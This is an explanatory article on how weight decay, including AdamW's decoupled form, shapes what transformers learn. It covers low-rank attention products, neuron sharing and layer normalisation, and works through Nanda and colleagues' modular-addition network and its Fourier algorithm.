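# Weight decay in transformer training and its effect on the structure of what the network learns

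## Weight decay, transformers and the structure of a learned algorithm

Weight decay shrinks every weight in a neural network by a small fraction at each training step. The weights are the adjustable numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs to produce an output. They start out random, and training changes them step by step until the outputs match known answers. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero regardless of those answers, so a weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it away from zero.

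Weight decay is an old and common method. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) takes its definition of weight decay from a 1988 paper by Hanson and Pratt. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) lists GPT-3, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and the image model ViT among the networks whose developers reported using it, all with a decay coefficient of λ = 0.1.

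Weight decay is usually used to prevent overfitting, where a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. It may also change how the network arrives at its answers. A large network can fit the same data with many different settings of its weights, some of which amount to different algorithms, and weight decay favours settings with small weights. Researchers have studied whether these are also the settings that a person can analyse and understand, mostly in small transformers, and have found mixed results.

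### How a small transformer computes

The transformer is the network design behind current language models. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer small enough to describe almost completely. Its task is addition modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112. For example, 100 and 20 give 7. The input is a sequence of three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and the network outputs its answer at the equals sign's position.

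The network looks up each token's embedding, a list of 128 numbers, in a table of weights and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running list at each position the residual stream, because every later layer adds its output to the list rather than replacing it.

An attention layer then moves information between positions. In this network, it has four attention heads, which work in parallel and add up their outputs. Each head has four weight matrices that act in two pairs. The product of the query and key matrices gives a score for every pair of positions, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. These shares determine where the head takes information from. The product of the output and value matrices determines what information the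 head copies from there and the form in which it adds that information to the residual stream.

After attention comes a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in the residual stream and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, an operation with the name ReLU. A further matrix carries the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream, and a last one, the unembedding, converts the stream into 113 numbers called logits, one for each possible answer. If x stands for the residual stream at the equals sign after attention, and small constant terms are left out, then

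logits = W_U (x + W_out ReLU(W_in x)).

The network's answer is the output with the largest logit. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss computed from the logits and the correct answer, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer.

The matrices contain about 226,000 weights in total. Nanda and colleagues trained them on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800 examples. A network of that size has ample room to store each training answer separately, and it also has room for a rule that works on all pairs. Either can give the same loss on the training examples.

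### The L2 penalty and decoupled weight decay

There are two ways to make weights shrink, and for the simplest training method they are the same. Write θ for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The gradient of that term is λθ, so plain gradient descent takes the step

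θ ← θ − η(∇L + λθ).

Decoupled weight decay leaves the loss alone and shrinks the weights directly:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L.

Multiplying out the brackets shows that these are one and the same update.

Most transformers, however, train with Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves each weight by η·m/√v (plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero). With an L2 penalty, the term λθ becomes part of the gradient and passes through the same division. In AdamW, the variant that Loshchilov and Hutter introduced, only the gradient of the loss passes through it:

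θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η·m/√v.

For example, two weights might both equal 1 while their loss gradients have typical sizes of 0.1 and 10. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the L2 penalty in Adam shrinks the first weight by about 0.0001 per step and the second by about 0.000001. This hundredfold difference comes only from the history of their gradients. AdamW's weight decay shrinks both by 0.00001 per step.

The contrast is even sharper for a weight that no longer receives a gradient from the loss. With an L2 penalty, the only gradient left is λθ. Adam divides this gradient by its typical size, so λ cancels and the weight at first moves towards zero by about η per step.

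Loshchilov and Hutter proved that when an optimiser rescales different weights differently, no L2 penalty strength makes the penalty equivalent to decoupled weight decay. In the simplified case where the rescaling stays fixed during training, they showed that decoupled decay equals an L2 penalty with an extra factor on each squared weight, which is larger for weights with larger past gradients. AdamW therefore shrinks those weights more than an ordinary L2 penalty would. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the equivalence between decoupled decay and an ordinary L2 penalty already fails for gradient descent with momentum, which steps along an average of recent gradients.

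Loshchilov and Hutter complained in 2017 that common software libraries offered an L2 penalty under the name "weight decay", so "Adam with weight decay" in an older paper may mean either an L2 penalty or decoupled weight decay.

### How fast an unsupported weight disappears

Once the loss stops depending on a weight, AdamW multiplies that weight by (1 − ηλ) at every step, so about e^(−ηλt) of it remains after t steps. The time constant, the number of steps after which 37% is left, is 1/(ηλ). The half-life is 0.693 times as long.

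Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which gives a half-life of 693 steps. The usual coefficient for language models is lower. *Straight to Zero* (2025), a study of learning-rate schedules, gives 0.1 as typical, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same value. The table pairs 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.0003 and also includes the default settings of PyTorch's *AdamW* implementation. Its last column applies each setting to a run of 40,000 steps, as long as Nanda and colleagues' training.

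| Setting | η | λ | Time constant (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Left after 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, Nanda and colleagues | 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 693 | practically nothing |
| Typical language-model λ | 0.0003 | 0.1 | about 33,000 | about 23,000 | 30% |
| PyTorch defaults | 0.001 | 0.01 | 100,000 | about 69,000 | 67% |

λ differs tenfold between the first two rows, but the speed of decay differs 33-fold. With the default settings, 10,000 training steps apply hardly any weight decay, since a weight that the gradient does not maintain still has 90% of its size.

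Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, showed that the weights under AdamW are a moving average of recent updates, taken over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. They varied dataset size and network width for image classifiers and small GPT-style language models. The best averaging window, measured in passes through the data, stayed roughly constant, so the best λ fell as the dataset grew. The best λ rose with width because wider networks need lower learning rates. They ran the language-model experiments with one random seed per setting. *Hyperparameter Transfer in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same rule to graph networks, holding ηλ fixed as the network grows.

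Apart from its part in the product ηλ, λ also limits how large a weight can become. If the loss pushes a weight steadily in one direction, Adam's rescaled gradient has a size of about 1, so each step adds about η to the weight's size while decay removes ηλ|θ|. Growth stops when the two are equal, at |θ| = 1/λ, which is about 1 for λ = 1 and about 10 for λ = 0.1. Wang and Aitchison found the corresponding pattern in trained networks, whose weights scale as 1/λ. They also proved that this limit does not affect the output of a network where multiplying all weights by a constant changes nothing. Layer normalisation can give some of the weights this property. Nanda and colleagues' network has no layer normalisation, so the size of its weights does affect its output.

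Papers also define λ differently. Loshchilov and Hutter wrote the shrinkage factor as (1 − λ), without the learning rate, so their λ = 0.001 gives the same decay as λ = 1 in PyTorch when the learning rate is 0.001. Many runs lower the learning rate during training, which also weakens the decay in PyTorch's version. Comparing λ values from different papers therefore requires knowing the optimiser, the form of the decay, the learning rate and its schedule, and the number of steps.

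### Features, circuits and grokking

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as whether a token follows an opening quotation mark. The network often represents a feature as a direction in the space of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes).

A circuit is a part of a network, made of weights and the units they connect, that carries out an identifiable computation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) defines circuits in terms of nodes and edges that can be counted. Each node is a single neuron, attention channel, or point at which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The edges are the non-zero weights between nodes. One circuit in the paper, which closes a quoted string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

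Two circuits can give identical answers on the training data but different answers on new data. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a task whose input is a row of thirty random 1s and 0s. The correct output depends only on whether the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s. A generalising circuit uses only those three digits, so it also works on rows outside the training set. A memorising circuit uses all thirty digits to tell the 1,200 training rows apart and stores the answer to each, so it does no better than chance on a new row.

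Grokking is generalisation that occurs long after a network has fit its training data. Alethea Power and colleagues first described it in small transformers. Nanda and colleagues' network reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs early, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about step 10,000, then climbed to nearly 100%.

### Four senses of "simpler structure"

Claims that weight decay makes a network simpler can mean at least four things.

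A network is *sparse* if few of its entries are non-zero, or few are large enough to matter. Sparsity depends on the basis, the set of axes along which one lists the entries. The neurons of an MLP supply natural axes because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no natural axes, since, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate it together with all the matrices that connect to it without changing the network's behaviour. For modular addition, the useful axes are wave frequencies.

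A *low-rank* matrix acts on few independent directions. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each direction, and its effective rank counts only the directions where that strength is not negligible. Rank is of particular interest in attention, where matrices are multiplied in pairs. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that applying weight decay to two matrices that are multiplied together amounts to penalizing the nuclear norm of their product, which is the sum of the product's singular values.

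A network is *modular* (in a sense unrelated to modular arithmetic) if it divides into parts that do separate jobs and interact little. Attention heads are separate by construction, since their outputs add up. Two heads can write to different parts of the residual stream and never affect each other, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

Finally, a network may be free of *superposition*, which means representing more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions. For example, three features in a plane can point 120 degrees apart. Reading any one of them then also picks up −½ of each of the others, but this error is tolerable if the features seldom occur together. The transformer's architecture encourages superposition because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The network above has 512 neurons and 128 dimensions.

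A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show that these properties can come apart. Compare

A = [1 1; 1 1] and B = [1 0; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. A has rank one, the lowest rank possible for a matrix that is not zero throughout, and yet not one of its entries is zero. Each of its outputs depends on both inputs, so it is not modular either. B has zeros in half its places and passes each input along a channel of its own, which makes it both sparser and more modular than A, but its rank is two, the maximum. If one turns the axes by 45 degrees, A becomes [2 0; 0 0], with a single non-zero entry. The sum of its squared entries is 4 before and after the turn, so an L2 penalty has the same value for the dense version and for the sparse one.

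Lowering a matrix's rank can increase superposition. A lower-rank matrix leaves fewer dimensions for whatever passes through it, so a network that keeps the same number of features must overlap them more. A drop in rank under weight decay is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network has become easier to understand.

### Measuring interpretability

"More interpretable" becomes testable once it refers to a number, and researchers use several.

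Gao and colleagues measured the size of the circuit that suffices for a task. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each a choice between two continuations, and for each task deleted as many nodes as they could while keeping the loss at a fixed target. The score is the number of edges that remain. It can be computed without knowing how the network solves the task, but a small circuit can still be hard to understand, and they call size "only a proxy". They also analyzed three circuits by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit.

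When researchers have a hypothesis about the algorithm, the natural measure is the share of variance it explains. Nanda and colleagues modelled the logits as a weighted sum of a few cosine waves, fitted the coefficients, and found that this formula explained 95% of the variance in the real logits. A high figure strongly supports the proposed algorithm, but a low one is ambiguous because the network may follow an equally orderly rule that nobody has thought of.

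Concentration in a few components takes less computation to measure. The Gini coefficient, also used to measure income inequality, is 0 when all entries are equal and approaches 1 when one entry out of many holds everything. For the four numbers 4, 0, 0, 0, it is 0.75. Nanda and colleagues used it to measure concentration in the strengths of the wave frequencies in their network's weights. Like sparsity itself, the coefficient depends on the basis, so computing it for the raw weights of the same network could give a quite different result.

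Ablation tests whether a component matters by removing it and measuring the loss again. Keeping only the supposed circuit shows whether it is sufficient, and deleting only the circuit shows whether it is necessary. Nanda and colleagues track both during training. For restricted loss, they keep only the frequencies that the finished network relies on. For excluded loss, they remove only those frequencies and measure the loss on the training data. This removal would leave a memorising circuit largely intact.

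The result of removing a component depends in part on how it is removed. Researchers can set the component to zero or fix it at its average value, and the second option usually disturbs the rest of the network less. When Nanda and colleagues removed the direct path around the MLP, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ with zeros and to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ with averages. Accuracy did not change in either case, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

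## Why a penalty on squared weights can leave few components

An L2 penalty on a single weight makes it smaller but never makes it zero. Suppose the loss on the data is ½(w − s)², which is smallest at w = s. Adding (λ/2)w² moves the minimum to w = s/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, this is two thirds of s, however small s is. The penalty's gradient is λw, which shrinks as w approaches zero, so even a small gradient from the data keeps the weight from reaching zero.

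A penalty on the absolute value, λ|w|, pulls w toward zero with the same strength λ at every distance from zero. For positive s, the minimum is then at w = s − λ if s is larger than λ, and at exactly zero otherwise. Statisticians use this penalty, called an L1 penalty or lasso, when they want a model with few non-zero coefficients. An L2 penalty can have the same effect in a neural network because the network multiplies weights together.

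### Products of two weights

Suppose the network uses w only as a product uv, and the L2 penalty applies to u and v. Many pairs give the same product. For w = 4, the pair 4 and 1 has a penalty of ½(16 + 1) = 8.5 (leaving out the factor λ), while the pair 2 and 2 has a penalty of 4. In general,

½(u² + v²) = ½(u − v)² + uv.

For positive w, the right-hand side is at least w, with equality when u = v = √w. For negative w, the same argument with v = −u gives |w|. The lowest penalty for a given w is therefore λ|w|, which is an L1 penalty. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) calls the link between weight decay and such penalties in two-layer networks "folklore" and traces the inequality behind it to work by Srebro and colleagues.

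The same threshold appears in the training steps. With squared error, the data push u by (s − uv)v, and the penalty pulls it back by λu. When u and v are equal and close to zero, these are roughly su and λu. Both shrink in proportion to u, so if λ is larger than s, the penalty stays stronger and the weights shrink toward zero. If a single weight replaces the product uv, the push from the data stays close to s as the weight nears zero, so the weight always stops shrinking before it gets there.

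### Products of two matrices

For matrices, the singular values take the place of |w|. Any matrix can be written as W = USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and S has the singular values on its diagonal. The factors A = U√S and B = √SVᵀ multiply to W. Their penalty, half the sum of their squared entries, is ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²), which equals the sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm of W. No other pair of factors with product W has a lower penalty.

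Kobayashi and colleagues showed that the correspondence also holds for local minima. If a differentiable loss depends on A and B only through their product W, each local minimum of the L2-penalised loss gives a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on W, among matrices whose rank the factors can reach. They note that training two factors may still follow a different path from training one matrix, and so end at a different minimum.

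They found an exact solution for a linear network trained to fit its targets by squared error, when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Under these conditions, they could treat each singular value separately. The table applies their formulas, with λ = 0.5, to a target with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2.

| Target singular value | One decayed matrix: s/(1 + λ) | Product of two decayed matrices: s − λ, or 0 |
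|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0 |

Weight decay on a single matrix shrinks every singular value by a third. The ratios between the values stay the same, so the matrix still has rank three and the same effective rank. Decaying the two factors of a product instead subtracts 0.5 from each of the two larger singular values and sets the smallest to zero, which leaves a matrix of rank two. The largest value also shrinks less than it does in the single matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues tested the prediction by running gradient descent on two five-by-five matrices. As they raised λ, each singular value of the product fell linearly, reaching zero when λ equaled the target for that singular value.

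Every attention head contains two such products, query-key and value-output. If a direction disappears from the query-key product, the head no longer compares tokens along it, and if one disappears from the value-output product, the head no longer copies the information along it. A real network has no target matrix that gives the threshold, but similarly, a direction stays at zero if using it would lower the loss by less than λ per unit of singular value.

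### Why the effect can begin early in training

Training of large networks usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so results about minima may not apply to them. Kobayashi and colleagues addressed this by tracking the difference between AᵀA and BBᵀ during training, which measures the imbalance between the two factors. When this difference is zero, the L2 penalty on the factors equals the nuclear-norm penalty on W.

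For two single weights, this difference is u² − v². Let g be the push that the loss exerts on the product uv. Under gradient descent with very small steps, u changes at the rate gv − λu and v at the rate gu − λv. The rate of change of u² is therefore 2guv − 2λu², and that of v² is 2guv − 2λv². The term from the loss is the same in both, so it cancels in the difference:

rate of change of (u² − v²) = −2λ(u² − v²).

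The imbalance decays exponentially for any loss, and without weight decay it stays at its starting value. The same cancellation works for matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues bounded the gap between the two penalties in terms of the imbalance, so the gap also shrinks exponentially as long as the factors stay bounded. For decoupled decay with momentum and noisy gradients, they found that the imbalance decays exponentially down to a level that depends on the noise and the momentum.

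The imbalance decays with a time constant of 1/(2ηλ) steps, half that of an unsupported weight. This is 500 steps for η = 0.001 and λ = 1, but about 17,000 for η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1. The product can take longer to become low-rank than to become balanced. In the example above, the imbalance fades at a rate of 2λ = 1, while the singular value with target 0.2, once small, fades at 2(λ − 0.2) = 0.6. A value with a target just below λ would take much longer to disappear.

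Adam rescales the gradients of u and v differently, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore tested AdamW on a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each input contained 20 pairs of tokens followed by one token from an earlier pair, and the network had to output the token paired with it. The imbalance still faded quickly, and it faded faster with stronger decay.

### Whole neurons and shared neurons

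An MLP also multiplies weights, but with a ReLU in between. A neuron with input weights w and output weights v contributes v·ReLU(w·x) to the layer's output. Doubling w and halving v leaves this contribution unchanged, because ReLU(2z) = 2ReLU(z) for every z. The same holds for any positive factor. By the same argument as for u and v, the penalty is therefore lowest when w and v have the same length, and it then equals λ‖w‖‖v‖.

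*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) builds on this balance, which holds at any minimum of an L2-penalised loss for every neuron whose activation function scales in this way. ReLU does, but smooth alternatives such as GELU do not. Rescaling each neuron so that its input weights have length one makes the total penalty λ times the sum of the lengths ‖v‖ over all neurons. Because these lengths are not squared, the penalty can remove a neuron completely. The remaining neurons typically have non-zero weights to every output, since the penalty acts on each neuron as a block rather than on individual connections.

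However, a network that minimises the penalised loss can still have many neurons. Suppose we split a neuron into two copies and divide each copy's input and output weights by √2. Each copy then contributes half the original output, and the total penalty is unchanged, so weight decay does not favour merging exact duplicates.

Shenouda and colleagues found a similar surplus of neurons when they compressed trained networks. They took VGG-19, an image classifier trained with weight decay, and looked for a smaller set of neurons that could reproduce the output of its last hidden layer. They reduced the layer from 512 neurons to 99 with almost no change in accuracy on new images, which went from 93.91% to 93.90%. The penalized sum of squared weights also hardly changed, going from 3,823 to 3,817.

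With several outputs, the penalty also depends on which neurons feed which outputs. Suppose two outputs use the same feature, with strengths 3 and 4, and every neuron's input weights have length one. Two separate neurons have a total penalty of 3 + 4 = 7 (again without λ). A single shared neuron has output weights (3, 4), so its penalty is their length, √(9 + 16) = 5, but both outputs must then use the same input weights. Shenouda and colleagues proved that if two neurons have sufficiently similar input weights and feed separate sets of outputs, replacing them with one shared neuron lowers the penalised loss. How similar they must be depends on λ and the data.

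This works against modularity, at least where two jobs can use the same features. If the jobs need different features, the theorem doesn't imply that the network will combine them, and it can remain modular under weight decay.

In the simulation that accompanies the proof, weight decay led the outputs to share neurons strongly, though conditions were favourable. Shenouda and colleagues generated 50 examples with two inputs and three outputs from a random ReLU network with five neurons. They fitted networks of 150 neurons to these examples for two million steps of Adam. With weight decay, 5 neurons remained active and served all three outputs. With an L1 penalty, 85 remained, and with no penalty, 130. The network that produced the data already shared its five neurons, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when the true solution has separate parts. The L1 coefficient was also a thousand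 times smaller than the weight decay coefficient, because the researchers chose the largest value of each at which the network still fitted the data.

### Rotation leaves the penalty unchanged

Rotating the axes leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, as in the earlier two-by-two example. A feature could enter a layer through one neuron with weight 1 or through four neurons with weight ½ each, and the squared weights would add up to 1 in both cases. An L1 penalty would favor the single neuron, because the absolute values add up to 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. An L2 penalty alone therefore does not favor aligning a feature with one neuron.

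Inside an attention head, nothing else in the loss provides a reason either. One can multiply A on the right by any rotation O and B on the left by its reverse, Oᵀ. The product AB, the loss and the penalty all stay the same. Take the two singular values that survive in the example above, 2.5 and 0.5. One possible first factor is

A = [1.58 0; 0 0.71],

with one channel of the head for each direction. Turning its axes by 45 degrees gives

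[1.12 −1.12; 0.5 0.5],

where both channels carry a mixture of both directions. The squared entries add up to 3 in either case. Weight decay can reduce the number of directions that a head uses, but someone who inspects its channels one at a time may still find them all active. The residual stream has the same freedom when the network has no layer normalisation.

MLP neurons are different because the ReLU gives them natural axes. The same function can be built from ReLU neurons in different ways, and weight decay favours the one with the smallest penalty. Any alignment with neurons comes from the ReLU together with the penalty, and the resulting neurons need not correspond to features a person would recognise.

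### What AdamW minimises instead

The derivations so far assume that training minimises the loss plus an L2 penalty, which AdamW doesn't do in general. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) studied AdamW when every step uses the whole training set. They proved that any point the weights converge to satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the plain loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. The proof assumes that the learning rate never rises and that its sum over all steps is infinite. It also assumes that the running average of squared gradients covers at least as long a window as the running average of gradients.

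The conditions include no shrinkage for weights below the limit of 1/λ. At the end point, the loss gradient for each of these weights must be exactly zero, just as it would be without weight decay. This is possible because Adam rescales even a tiny gradient into a step large enough to offset the decay.

In the example with λ = 0.5, the limit is 2. The singular values 3, 1 and 0.2 need factors with diagonal entries of 1.73, 1 and 0.45, all below the limit. AdamW could therefore converge to the exact fit and keep all three directions, so this theorem does not predict low rank. An L2 penalty would remove one of the directions.

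Unlike an L2 penalty, the limit also depends on how a vector's length is divided among its weights. With λ = 1, it allows the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) but not (2, 0, 0, 0), although both have length 2. Where the limit matters, it favours spreading a quantity over many weights, which is the opposite of sparsity.

Xie and Li tested the limit of 1/λ on a small two-layer transformer trained on newspaper text, with λ = 1 and λ = 2. The largest weight fell below or settled near the limit in three of the four settings of Adam's averaging, but exceeded it in the default setting. Their bound requires the decay to be slow compared with the averaging, unless both of Adam's averages have the same length. The default setting doesn't meet this condition, because it averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps, while the time constant of the decay was only about 300 steps for λ = 1.

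They also expect that weights will not reach the limit when gradients are very noisy, as they are when each step uses a small sample of the data. Adam then divides mainly by the size of the noise, which I will write as σ, instead of the size of the average gradient. If σ stays fixed, the average gradient at the end point is −λσθ. This is the condition for an L2 penalty of strength λσ, in line with Loshchilov and Hutter's result for fixed rescaling. For a product uv whose factors have noise levels σᵤ and σᵥ, the lowest penalty is

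λ√(σᵤσᵥ)·|uv|.

If σ is fixed, the penalty again contains an absolute value, so exact zeros are possible. In practice σ varies. The gradient of u contains v as a factor, so the noise in that gradient shrinks when v does, and the pull towards zero can weaken too. The argument for low rank under AdamW is therefore plausible but incomplete.

Kobayashi and colleagues also connect AdamW to an L2 penalty, through the small constant ε in Adam's denominator. Near convergence, when the gradients are much smaller than ε, the denominator is roughly ε for every weight, so Adam no longer equalises the gradients. AdamW's end points then match those of an L2 penalty with a strength of about ελ. Kobayashi and colleagues used ε = 10⁻⁸ for their language models, so with λ = 0.1 the equivalent penalty would be 10⁻⁹, far too weak to remove a direction of any importance. Yet they measured lower attention ranks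 with stronger decay in networks trained with AdamW, so the low rank must come from training dynamics that this end-point argument doesn't capture.

### When layer normalisation cancels the scale

The argument also assumes that shrinking the weights changes the function, which isn't true of weights that feed into layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales its input to a standard size, so if all the weights that produce this input shrink by the same factor, the output stays the same (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Shrinking these weights can therefore make the L2 penalty on them as small as one likes without changing what the network computes, so the penalty no longer favours one function over another.

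Weight decay still changes the effective learning rate of these weights, even though only their direction matters, as Xie and Li note in their review of earlier work. A training step of length d turns a weight vector of length r by an angle of about d/r. Decay shortens the vector, so the same step turns it further.

One can estimate where this leads. If scaling the weights has no effect on the loss, the gradient is perpendicular to them, so a plain gradient step adds d² to the squared length r². Decay removes about 2ηλr². These balance when r² = d²/(2ηλ), and each step then turns the weights by an angle of

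d/r = √(2ηλ).

The formula gives about 2.6 degrees per step for η = 0.001 and λ = 1, and about 0.4 degrees for η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1. It is an approximation for Adam, whose steps are only roughly perpendicular, but it still shows that a larger λ can act much like a larger learning rate. An experiment that varies only λ may therefore change the network's structure through faster learning, without any preference for small weights. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes the role of weight decay in large single-pass training runs mainly in terms of stability and convergence.

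Normalisation does not make the scale of every weight in a transformer irrelevant. In the common design that normalises the input to each attention layer and MLP, the query and key matrices come after the normalisation. Shrinking them makes the attention shares more even, so their size still matters and the argument for a low-rank product still applies. For the matrices that write to the residual stream, only their common scale stops mattering. If one head's value and output matrices shrink while everything else stays the same, that head contributes less relative to the rest. Weight decay can still remove directions from the head, but the penalty's effect now depends on the head's share of the stream as well as its absolute size.

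In the preprint *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) tested how much scale matters for modular addition. They trained one-layer transformers in Nanda and colleagues' setup, varying where they applied layer normalisation. For the network without layer normalisation, they recomputed the training loss after rescaling the MLP's input vector to length 1. This loss was much higher than the actual loss while the network was memorising, and fell as the network began to generalise. The memorised answers therefore depended on the size of the MLP's input as well as its direction.

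Layer normalisation before the MLP rescales the MLP's input to a standard size, and the network with this design generalised earliest. Networks with normalisation before attention, in both places or in neither also generalised, and all four developed embeddings built from periodic waves, in results averaged over five random seeds. When Singh and colleagues normalised only the inputs to the queries and keys, the network had not generalised after 10,000 passes through the data. The periodic solution therefore doesn't require weight decay to control the size of the MLP's input, although the decay still acts on the weights inside the MLP, whose scale the normalisation doesn't fix.

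## Modular addition: a network that comes to rely on a few frequencies

Much of the work on weight decay and learned algorithms builds on Nanda and colleagues' 2023 study of modular addition. They trained the small transformer described at the beginning (one layer, four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons) to add modulo 113, using 30% of all pairs and AdamW with λ = 1. Each step used every training pair, so one step is one epoch. After training, they worked out from the weights how the network computes its answers.

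### Adding numbers as angles

Suppose the numbers 0 to 112 are equally spaced around a circle. Each number then has an angle, and adding two angles adds the numbers modulo 113, because a full turn leads back to the start. The numbers don't have to go around in order. If each number is k places past the one before it, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the angle goes around the circle as a runs from 0 to 113. There are 56 distinct frequencies, since k and 113 − k give mirror images of the same circle.

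The network's method, which Nanda and colleagues call Fourier multiplication, begins with the embedding table. For each frequency in use, the table supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a's point on the circle. The network doesn't have to calculate them, since a table can hold any list of 113 values. The attention layer and the MLP then combine the coordinates of a and b into those of a + b:

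cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The last matrices compare this point with the point for each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights, so this step needs only a weighted sum. The result is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network adds these scores over several frequencies to get the logit for c.

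Take 100 + 20 with k = 14. Each step from one number to the next is a turn of 44.6 degrees. Leaving out full turns, 100 lies at 140.2 degrees and 20 at 172.0 degrees, so their coordinates are (−0.77, 0.64) and (−0.99, 0.14). The coordinates of the sum are

cosine: (−0.77)(−0.99) − (0.64)(0.14) = 0.67

sine: (0.64)(−0.99) + (−0.77)(0.14) = −0.74.

This is the point at 312.2 degrees, where 7 also lies, so 7 gets a score of 1. Although 8 gets only 0.712, 15 gets 0.998, because the eight steps of 44.6 degrees from 7 to 15 almost complete a full turn.

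Any single frequency has this problem. The 113 points are evenly spaced around the circle, so the right answer always has neighbours 3.2 degrees away that score 0.998. These neighbours are different numbers at different frequencies, so a second frequency can separate them from the right answer. The table gives the scores of four candidates for 100 + 20 at the five frequencies the network came to use.

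| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −2.0 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.4 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer has a higher total than the answer 23, so the right answer leads by at least 2.4. With one frequency, it leads by only 0.0015. To raise the lead to 10, a network would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500 with one frequency, but only by about 4 with these five. Large factors require large weights, so weight decay heavily penalizes relying on a single frequency.

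### How the network multiplies

The products in the first two formulas are difficult to compute because a weighted sum cannot multiply two inputs. An attention head can, because it multiplies the information it copies by an attention share, and both depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues found that the share each head gives to a is about one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b, at a single frequency. Nearly all the rest goes to b. In two of the heads, the copied information consists mostly of waves at the same frequency as the share, so the output of these heads contains the required products. The MLP also creates products, because it applies ReLU, a nonlinear function, to a sum of waves.

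The other two heads do something that Nanda and colleagues had not predicted from the algorithm. Their shares vary in opposite directions and cancel, so together they copy a and b in constant proportions at all five frequencies. This only makes the embeddings larger. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the weights in the embedding table small, and that the network compensates by using these two heads to amplify the table's output. We would expect this from the earlier result on products, since the penalty for a given product is lowest when its factors are equal in size. If they are right, a network with larger embeddings wouldn't need this amplification.

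### Evidence for the algorithm

The embedding table has non-negligible entries at only six of the 56 frequencies. Later parts of the network make significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies. The matrix that maps the neurons' outputs to the logits is almost exactly a sum of ten terms, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along these ten directions, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' outputs.

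Most individual neurons also specialise in a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, waves of one frequency and their products explain more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity. Frequency 14, for example, has 44 such neurons, and their connections to the logits consist almost entirely of waves of frequency 14. The network therefore uses only a few frequencies but still has hundreds of active neurons, so counting active neurons would not reveal the simplification.

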